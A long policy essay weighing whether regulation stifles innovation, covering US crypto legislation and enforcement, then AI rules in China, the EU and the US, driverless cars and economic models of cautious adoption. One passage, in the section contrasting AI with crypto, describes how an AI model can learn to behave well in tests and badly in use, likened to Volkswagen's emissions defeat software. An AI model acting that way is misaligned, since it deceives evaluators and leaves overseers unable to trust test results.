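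Most of the Act's requirements had not taken effect by then. EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) notes that the framework for issuers supervised by the main federal bank regulator starts on 18 January 2027. Tether's response is better evidence that the law changed what companies make. The company had avoided Europe's rules, but in September 2025 it announced a separate stablecoin to meet the American ones.

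### The CLARITY Act and its substitutes

The GENIUS Act did not cover exchanges or most other tokens. The House of Representatives passed a broader bill, the CLARITY Act, in July 2025. According to Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, the bill would divide authority over tokens between the SEC and the CFTC, create a registration system for exchanges, and require them to keep customers' assets separate from their own.

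The bill cleared the Senate Banking Committee in May 2026 and then stalled. According to Steptoe's *Clarity Delayed*, the main disputes were over ethics provisions and rewards paid on crypto deposits. On 15 September, a motion to begin considering the bill failed by 49 votes to 50, short of the 60 it needed. Every Democrat who voted opposed it, along with four Republicans. Davis-Diver's *The Big Crypto Whiff* (2026) reports that one of the four had switched sides for procedural reasons and the others were worried about lending by community banks.

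Senator Cynthia Lummis, who supports the bill, accused its opponents of rejecting protection for customers' funds. The Senate never voted on custody separately, so the rule best supported by evidence from 2022 failed along with much more disputed provisions. The bill expires on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, and Democrats won both chambers in November's elections. Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, thinks the bill is unlikely to pass before then and a new Democratic version is more likely. Bulusu (2026), in *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process*, cites a report by Bybit and DefiLlama Research with a similar view of the bill's chances.

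With the crypto bill stalled in Congress, regulators took on the job of clarifying the law, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Agencies to Set Crypto Policy as Bill Stalls, Limiting Industry’s Gains* (2026). An interpretation by the SEC and CFTC (2026), which took effect on 23 March, sorts tokens into five groups and leaves only one subject to securities law. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that bitcoin, ether, Solana and XRP all fall outside that group. The interpretation resolves much of Peirce's complaint that the SEC had never written down which tokens it considered securities.

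In August the SEC proposed letting projects sell tokens without full registration. One exemption would cover sales of up to $5 million over four years, and another up to $75 million a year. Both would require some disclosure, and projects using the larger one would also have to publish financial statements. A cheaper route matters most to small projects. Blockstack's clearance in 2019 cost about $2 million, which would be 40 per cent of a $5 million sale but less than 3 per cent of a $75 million one. According to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes “Regulation Crypto Assets”* (2026), the proposal would also let a token leave the securities regime once its issuer certified that it had finished, or permanently stopped, the work it had promised.

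These measures reduce the cost of launching a token but do little about the failures of 2022. Ordinary trading in tokens that are not securities remains in the gap in federal law, which only Congress can close. In December 2025 the CFTC began allowing ordinary crypto trading on exchanges it already supervised, but other exchanges do not have to come under its supervision. The CFTC is also short of staff and money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Crypto Bill Languishes in Senate, Leaving Tiny CFTC in Limbo* (2026). Later officials can reverse an interpretation more easily than a law, so companies planning ten years ahead still face regulatory uncertainty.

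Established stock exchanges have also objected. Their international federation, whose members include Nasdaq, warned the SEC against exemptions that weaken core investor protections, according to the law firm Benesch. The stock exchanges have a commercial interest, since they could lose business to crypto exchanges.

### What followed looser enforcement

American enforcement had already changed by then. The SEC dropped its lawsuits against Coinbase in February 2025 and Binance in May, and the Justice Department closed its specialist crypto unit in April. Paul Atkins became SEC chairman that month and soon launched a programme to modernise the agency's crypto rules, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) describes.

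Investment in crypto rose after the period of strict enforcement, as it should have if enforcement had been suppressing innovation. The crypto firm Galaxy estimates that venture capital investment in crypto grew from about $11.5 billion in 2024 to roughly $20 billion in 2025. Circle, the company behind USDC, and the exchanges Bullish and Gemini all went public in New York. But the 2025 total included a single $2 billion investment in Binance, an established company, and was still well below the totals for 2021 and 2022, when regulators were less friendly. Rising token prices also attracted money, though prices later fell. Daodu reports that ether dropped from almost $5,000 in August 2025 to about $1,840 in mid-November 2026.

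Critics point to memecoins, which are tokens that are based on a joke or a celebrity and have no product behind them. Donald Trump launched one on 17 January 2025, three days before his inauguration. Its price passed $70 within two days, then fell by more than 80%. Chainalysis calculated for The New York Times that about 813,000 wallets lost a combined $2 billion within three weeks, an average of nearly $2,500 each. In February, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promoted a token called LIBRA that collapsed within hours.

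Looser enforcement cannot be the whole cause of these losses. Trump's memecoin went on sale while Gensler still ran the SEC, and the agency's staff did not state that memecoins are generally not securities until 27 February 2025. Pump.fun, a website that lets anyone create a memecoin in minutes, had started in January 2024. Sellers in early 2025 may have expected leniency from the new administration, but many had been willing to take the legal risk before then. Stricter officials would also have had trouble applying the Howey test to a token whose promoters promise no work. Custody rules would not have prevented these losses, which came from falling prices.

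### Three views of what rules would do

Feinstein and Werbach expect good rules to help crypto grow. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Why Regulation Won’t Harm Cryptocurrencies*, Feinstein argues that regulation drives out money launderers and fraudsters, which makes ordinary investors more comfortable. He attributes Coinbase's $85 billion stock market value in April 2021 partly to investors' trust in American regulation. The example is weak, because Coinbase's value had dropped to about $60 billion when the interview was published, and token prices were very high at the time. Japan's recovery from the Mt. Gox and Coincheck disasters supports his argument better, though nobody knows how large its market would have been under looser rules.

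The economist Tyler Cowen worries that hasty rules would entrench incumbents. Large exchanges can afford lawyers and licences, and they can lobby for rules that suit their own products. Bankman-Fried lobbied for the bill that would have given the CFTC power over ordinary crypto trading, and the $100,000 cost of a BitLicense application was a much heavier burden for a start-up than for Coinbase. In Europe, however, the largest stablecoin left the market because its issuer did not want to meet the rules, and smaller rivals gained an opening. A rule's effect on incumbents depends on who can meet it most cheaply and whether the dominant firm is willing to meet it.

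After FTX failed, the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kim Schoenholtz argued in the Financial Times that governments should "let crypto burn". They feared that regulation would make a useless and risky industry look respectable, draw in more customers and banks, and eventually lead to public bailouts. Davis-Diver similarly argues that the CLARITY Act would have given an industry full of fraud "the appearance of legitimacy". She also reports that crypto companies had spent $206 million on the 2026 elections by September, more than any other corporate interest. This spending shows that they expected to gain from the law, but not whether the public would have lost.

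Cecchetti and Schoenholtz agree with Feinstein that rules create trust and that trust brings in customers, but they disagree with him about whether more customers would be a good thing. Their own policy also needs some rules, because banks will not stay out of crypto unless regulators keep them out.

### How much the lost innovation would have to be worth

People who call crypto useful usually mean stablecoins. Someone in Argentina or Nigeria can use them to hold dollars when the local currency is losing value, and migrant workers can use them to send money home, often for less than a bank charges. But most stablecoin transactions are part of crypto trading. The consultancy McKinsey and the data company Artemis estimated that genuine payments came to about $390 billion in 2025, or roughly 1 per cent of all stablecoin transactions, though they had more than doubled in a year.

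A rough calculation shows why this dispute matters for premise 4. Suppose a custody rule prevents one loss the size of FTX's $8 billion shortfall every ten years, or $0.8 billion a year, and reduces useful innovation by 1 per cent. Suppose also that a much broader licensing law prevents the same loss but reduces useful innovation by 10 per cent.

| Value of crypto innovation to society per year | Cost of the custody rule | Cost of the broad law |
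|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| $5 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |

If crypto innovation is worth little or nothing, both rules save more than they cost. If it is worth $50 billion a year, the custody rule still does, but the broad law costs six times as much as it saves. The percentages are invented, and the estimated benefit is probably too high, because some of the money FTX's customers lost went to other people instead of disappearing. The estimated costs may also be too high, since innovation that moves to another country is not lost to the world.

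Premise 4 is therefore strongest for custody rules. FTX Japan and LedgerX could still run exchanges under such rules, which mainly stopped them from using customers' assets for themselves. A full-reserve rule restricts innovation more because it rules out a whole type of stablecoin, though few people would argue that more stablecoins of that type are needed after TerraUSD's collapse.

Requiring every token seller to register could do far more harm to innovation. Most projects that sold tokens in the 2017–2018 boom failed, so a ban on unregistered sales would have saved many buyers from losses. But such a ban in 2014 would also have covered the sale in which the developers of Ethereum, the ledger that uses ether, raised about $18 million. Ethereum later carried a large share of the world's stablecoins and decentralised finance. A regulator in 2014 could not have known which of the many proposed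 tokens would matter, any more than app developers could tell which of their apps would succeed.

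## Whether these lessons carry over to AI

Premise 5 of the argument from crypto is that AI is similar enough for the same conclusions to hold. Ordinary finance had used custody rules for decades before Japan applied them to FTX's local unit. AI rules are much newer, and researchers have measured few of their effects on innovation. China has regulated generative AI the longest.

### Approval before launch in China

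China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Providers must use lawful training data, protect users and deal with prohibited content. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and file details with the regulator. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), the rules cover services offered to the public but not internal research. A laboratory can therefore train a model freely, but it needs the regulator's agreement to release a chatbot to the public.

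The search company Baidu released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to a limited number of users in March 2023 and to the general public on 31 August, according to ABS-CBN's *China's Baidu rolls out ChatGPT rival to public*. Abiri says the delay lasted about six months and that Chinese media blamed it on the new rules. But the Measures had been in force for only two weeks when Baidu got its approval, so most of the wait came before the final rules took effect. Because of the delay, Baidu lost sales and missed some of the learning it could have gained from the "massive" feedback it expected from a wider public.

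The wait for regulatory approval probably did little harm to Baidu's position at home. Fan (2023), in *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models*, names seven other companies and institutes, including ByteDance, that opened their models on the same day as Baidu. Baidu had also built Ernie into its search engine while it waited (Free Malaysia Today, *Baidu AI bot gets Chinese regulatory OK*, 2023).

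The number of approved services has grown quickly since then. The table's figures come from Cui (2025) for the first two dates, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) for the third, and a notice by the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (2026), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, for the last.

| End of | Generative AI services that had completed filing |
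|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 |

The pace rose from about 37 services a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in 2026. Another 955 applications that run on someone else's approved model had completed a simpler local registration. These figures show that an AI industry can grow even when services need approval before launch. They don't show whether approval suppressed other services, because nobody counts the ones that firms abandoned or made blander to get through. The total would also rise in any growing industry where filing is compulsory. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) attributes the surge since 2023 almost entirely to the commercial spread of generative AI.

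Chinese laboratories have also produced models that rattled American investors, notably DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 eighteen months later. The approval rules had little to do with this, since they don't govern research. Public money helped too. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists state-guided investment funds and vouchers for computing power, and warns that nobody can yet separate their effect from that of good engineering.

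American export controls may have influenced Chinese research more than China's own rules did. Abiri notes that DeepSeek trained its model on a restricted type of chip, and argues that the controls pushed Chinese developers to get more out of less computing power. If so, the controls redirected Chinese research, though not in the way the American government intended. The best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones in late 2026, and a shortage of advanced chips explains that gap better than the filing system does.

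### Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets duties for general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT. Its most demanding rules cover "high-risk" uses in fields such as hiring, education and healthcare. These rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Most would be delayed until as late as December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) explains that the technical standards that firms would need in order to comply were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the national governments provisionally agreed on the later dates.

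Any effect the high-risk rules have had so far therefore comes from people expecting them. Critics of the Act often cite products that reached Europe late, but the best-known cases involve older laws, either the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act, which regulates how the largest platforms treat competitors.

| Product | What happened | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for four weeks from 31 March 2023 | GDPR |
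| Google's Bard | Reached the EU in July 2023, almost four months after the United States | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence | Reached EU iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American ones | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's Llama models that read images | Withheld from the EU from 2024 | Mainly GDPR |

Apart from the Italian case, these are anecdotes, and the explanations for the last two came from companies that were lobbying against the laws they blamed. Two economists, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, measured the effect of Italy's block by comparing the output of programmers there with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around such blocks rose. The harm was real but brief, partly because the block was easy to evade.

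Studies of investment are inconclusive. After the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, the number of new AI start-ups in the EU fell relative to the United States. But that comparison would also reflect anything else that favoured American start-ups in those years, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT during that period. Patents, product approvals and venture capital for medical AI showed no lasting change. Investment totals are especially unreliable because a single funding round can turn a country's bad year into a record one. Very large deals make up about 73 per cent of the value of AI investment worldwide, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026).

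The GDPR is a rough guide to how the AI Act may affect investment. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* reports that American investors put about $1.6 billion a year less into EU ventures after the GDPR took effect, a drop of 13 per cent, but that investment by Europeans did not fall significantly and the American decline shrank over time. Funcas expects the AI Act to have a similar effect, which is a reasonable forecast but not evidence of what the Act will do.

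Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, and 60 per cent said they had not. The changes came largely from data handling and safety checks. Without knowing what the features did, we cannot tell how many were useful and how many were ones the rules were meant to remove.

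### American rules, written and unwritten

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). It does not require approval. Nobody has measured its effect on innovation, but the leading companies kept releasing models throughout 2026, and several had published safety frameworks before the law required it, which suggests that the burden is small.

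SB 53's heaviest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue, much like the French duties that applied at 50 employees. But the French duties were expensive for a 50-employee firm. If complying with SB 53 cost $5 million a year, a company whose annual revenue grew from $499 million to $600 million would spend only about a twentieth of the extra revenue on compliance.

The federal government intervened far more abruptly, without any new AI law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice, although an executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework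 and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

The June order delayed use of the two models by nineteen days, and there is no published estimate of how much the delay harmed their users. The order could have a larger effect on later investment because of regulatory uncertainty, since developers may not know which models need clearance or what requirements those models must meet. SB 53 at least specifies what a company must file and when.

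Much of the American debate is about who should make the rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year block on state AI laws. Abiri notes that its supporters warned the country would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the block. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that three major proposals to regulate advanced AI were before Congress in early December 2026, and that none would override stronger state laws. The objection to fifty different rulebooks resembles Bradford's point about Europe's fragmented market. It is strong where state laws conflict but weak where several states require much the same documents, and neither side has measured the cost of complying with different state laws.

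### Driverless cars

Driverless cars provide better evidence, because crashes can be counted and California has required permits for years. Waymo, a sister company of Google, grew under that system and others to more than half a million rides a week. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). On 11 November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets.

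Waymo grew rapidly under California's permit rules, but it might have grown faster without them. It also expanded in Arizona and Texas, where the rules were lighter. California's rules displaced some activity to other states. Tesla started its robotaxi service in June 2025 in Texas rather than California, where it had no permit to carry passengers without a driver. California suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. The accident and the cost of competing with Waymo probably contributed as much to that decision as the suspension did.

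### Where AI differs from crypto

AI covers too many products for a single answer to premise 5. Driverless cars and frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) differ from each other about as much as either differs from a crypto exchange.

| | Crypto exchange in 2022 | Driverless car | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials measure the harm? | Yes, by comparing assets with what customers are owed | Yes, in injuries per mile | Only in part, since the worst feared harms have not happened |
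| Is there a tested remedy? | Segregation and audits | Staged permits and recalls | Tests and monitoring, with known gaps |
| Can anyone undo the damage? | Partly, through compensation | Not deaths, but an operator can ground the fleet | A company can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights |
| Can the developer move? | Easily | Not away from its passengers | Research can move, but customers stay put |
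| How fast does the product change? | Slowly, as far as custody is concerned | Over years | Over months |

The lack of a tested remedy is the most serious difference. A custody inspector can check a bank balance, but there is no comparable check for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Developers train models on human ratings, test them before release and monitor their use, but a model can behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, whereas an AI model can learn to respond differently to test-like situations without anyone intending it. A rule that rewards good test results could therefore produce models that pass the tests but still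 behave badly in use.

This also makes a technology-forcing rule riskier for frontier AI than it was for car exhausts, because catalytic converters had already worked in trials when Congress set its limits. The gap does not affect every AI rule. A company that uses AI to approve loans or read X-rays is doing existing work in a new way, and lenders and device makers already follow rules with a long track record. Aviation has also used incident reporting for a long time.

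Whether a release can be reversed depends on how the developer makes the model available. The government's June order took two models out of use at once, which was possible because Anthropic ran them on computers it controlled. Nobody can do that with a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Abiri notes that Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023 and that people soon built many derivative models.

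AI developers can move research more easily than sales. FTX could serve the world from the Bahamas with a small staff and some software. An AI company can also train models abroad, although the largest models need enormous data centres. But if a country's law applies to whatever is sold there, the company can avoid it only by giving up its customers in that country. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the coming law, but it stayed. Companies are more likely to respond to a strict market by launching later or leaving out features, as in the European table above.

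### The Collingridge dilemma

The speed of change makes it hard to know when to regulate. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*). By the time the need is obvious, people depend on the technology and change has become expensive. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) connects this dilemma with the "pacing problem", in which legal institutions move more slowly than technology.

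The AI Act ran into both problems. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered specific uses of AI and set no duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and legislators had to add rules for such models late in the process.

Numerical thresholds also go out of date. The AI Act and SB 53 single out models by the amount of computing used to train them. Abiri reports that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell roughly tenfold, from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022. At that pace, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. A threshold set just low enough to cover models with that capability now would soon no longer cover them.

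History supports the first half of the dilemma, that early rules are written before anyone knows how a technology will develop, better than the second, that late rules come when it is too entrenched to change. The Red Flag Act ended up applying to cars, which lawmakers had not foreseen. But CFCs were in refrigerators all over the world by 1987, and manufacturers still largely replaced them. Late rules can still change a technology if a substitute is within reach.

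Eguiluz and colleagues believe flexible law can escape the dilemma, and they present the AI Act as a model because it provides for regulatory sandboxes and testing in real conditions. They cite aviation, where the chance of a fatal accident fell from one in 25,000 departures in 1959 to one in 29 million, though better engines and navigation must account for some of that improvement along with regulation. They also define innovation as only responsible innovation, which settles much of the dispute by definition, because a rule that eliminates an irresponsible product then cannot count as a loss.

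### Why possible disaster can justify slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the case for caution mathematically. Each sector of an economy can use an old technology or a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology might cause a disaster that damages every sector using it, and some of those sectors can't switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

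If the two technologies start out equally productive, a sector should switch once

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

*N* and *O* are the sector's annual output with the new and old technology, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector is then stuck. Damage is *δ* times the new technology's output. The brackets contain what a stuck sector loses for ever, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output. The discount rate is *ρ*, and the old and new technologies grow at *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ.

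In the economists' example, the initial probability of disaster is 20 per cent, a disaster that is coming takes twenty years on average to arrive, half of the sectors using the technology get stuck, and damage ranges from one to five times output. The discount rate is 4 per cent and the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. Their formula gives these results if no disaster has happened yet:

| Year | Probability that a disaster is still coming | Best share of sectors using a technology that grows 2.6% a year | Best share if it grows 3.8% a year |
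|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0 | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

The better technology should spread more slowly after the first couple of decades, because its damage grows along with it and never stops. A permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of 71 if growth is 2.6 per cent and 500 if it is 3.8 per cent. Unregulated firms would adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe. They see the AI Act's risk categories as a step in that direction.

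The long delays depend on assumptions that call for caution, according to the paper. If society could repair the damage after ten years, the same loss would be worth only 9 or 10 today, whatever the growth rate, and the paradox would largely disappear. The speed of learning matters just as much. If a coming disaster took two years to arrive on average instead of twenty, full adoption would be best after about 12 or 13 years, compared with 43 and 59 in the original example. Where damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth should lead to faster adoption. The model also breaks down if the technology grows faster than the 4 per cent discount rate, because the benefits then become infinite, and some forecasts for AI are well above that rate.

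### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology. Gans (2024) instead assumes that harms such as misinformation and disrupted education are hard to assess without real use, according to a summary in Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*. If so, people learn little by waiting, and faster adoption brings both the benefits and the knowledge sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

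People learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. Waymo could not have learned how its cars handle freeway construction without driving them, but some side effects of a technology appear only after years, however many people use it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, include both kinds of learning in a model where a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that cannot be scaled back. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator but cares too little about harm, or gains too much from success. They prove that the best guarantee against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's scale at each date and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. A firm that stays below the cap has seen a reason for caution, and its restraint also benefits everyone else.

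An adaptive limit is also the only such policy that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later, which matters because a threat to shut down a popular technology is not very believable. California's treatment of driverless cars looks much like an adaptive limit. The state allowed them on city streets first and freeways later, then withdrew freeway access when something went wrong. A limit of this kind needs a measure of scale. Miles and roads work for cars, but for a general-purpose model, neither the number of users nor the computing used in training measures danger very well. The proof also concerns worst cases, so a regulator who cares about the average result might allow more.

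### What slower AI would cost

Writers at the R Street Institute and at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, object that caution also harms people. Thierer has long argued that a policy built around worst-case scenarios prevents the best ones. The argument is easiest to make with road safety. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If driverless cars took over a tenth of all driving and prevented 80 per cent of the deaths on those miles, each year of delay would mean about 3,200 more deaths. As with a drug that arrives late, nobody could identify the people who died because of the delay. Waymo's figure is for injuries rather than deaths and comes from the company itself, but even half the effect would be large.

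In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29 per cent more cancers than standard screening and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. A rule that kept such a system out of hospitals for two years would leave some tumours undetected. Unclear liability can also hold back new technology. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo which found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it emerged that product liability might extend to the companies that supplied their materials.

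These are strong arguments against slow approval of useful products. They are weaker against rules for frontier models, because a safety framework under SB 53 does not delay mammograms. The kind of testing that regulators ask for is also what made both examples convincing. But the distinction between approving products and regulating frontier models is getting harder to maintain, because general-purpose models do a growing amount of specialised scientific work, and a rule that delays a model also delays that work.

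### The race with China

Critics of AI rules add that a cautious country will lose to a reckless one. OpenAI told the American government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google called for policies that would preserve America's lead. Abiri sets out the fullest version of the argument before attacking it. In this version, the leading country's advantages compound. It builds the biggest data centres, fits its models into software that businesses find hard to replace, and uses AI to improve its intelligence gathering and military planning. Regulation would therefore harm the country's security as well as its companies' profits, according to this argument.

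Abiri replies that leads in AI do not last. On a popular website where users compare chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though private investment in American AI that year was $109 billion, nearly twelve times China's. Knowledge spreads through published models, leaks and researchers who change jobs.

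The figures overstate the convergence. When the best models all approach full marks on a test, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if one is still much better at harder tasks. Chinese models were still behind nearly two years after the gap had supposedly almost vanished. A lead of a few months may also matter more than it used to, because AI now does part of the research that produces the next model.

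Abiri's other reply is that good rules slow progress only a little. Some of his evidence comes from finance, where he says the British sandbox cut the time firms needed for authorisation by 40 per cent. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58 per cent. But IBM adopted those standards voluntarily, and clearing data is only one step in building a model. Abiri also presents, as evidence specific to AI, a survey in which 57 per cent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets, so it belongs to the debate over crypto. He concedes that bad rules can do great damage, citing estimates that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

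His two replies are in tension. A rule that delays a country's models by six months eliminates a six-month lead, so even modest delays matter when leads are short. But a short lead is also less valuable, so the argument depends on what a country could do with a few months' advantage. China made Baidu wait almost half a year for a public launch and still requires approval, which weakens the claim that a rival would exploit any pause. But those rules don't restrict research, where the countries mostly compete. An American rule that applied only to public release would therefore do little to reduce an American lead, while a rule that stopped training for half a year could eliminate most of it unless China stopped too.
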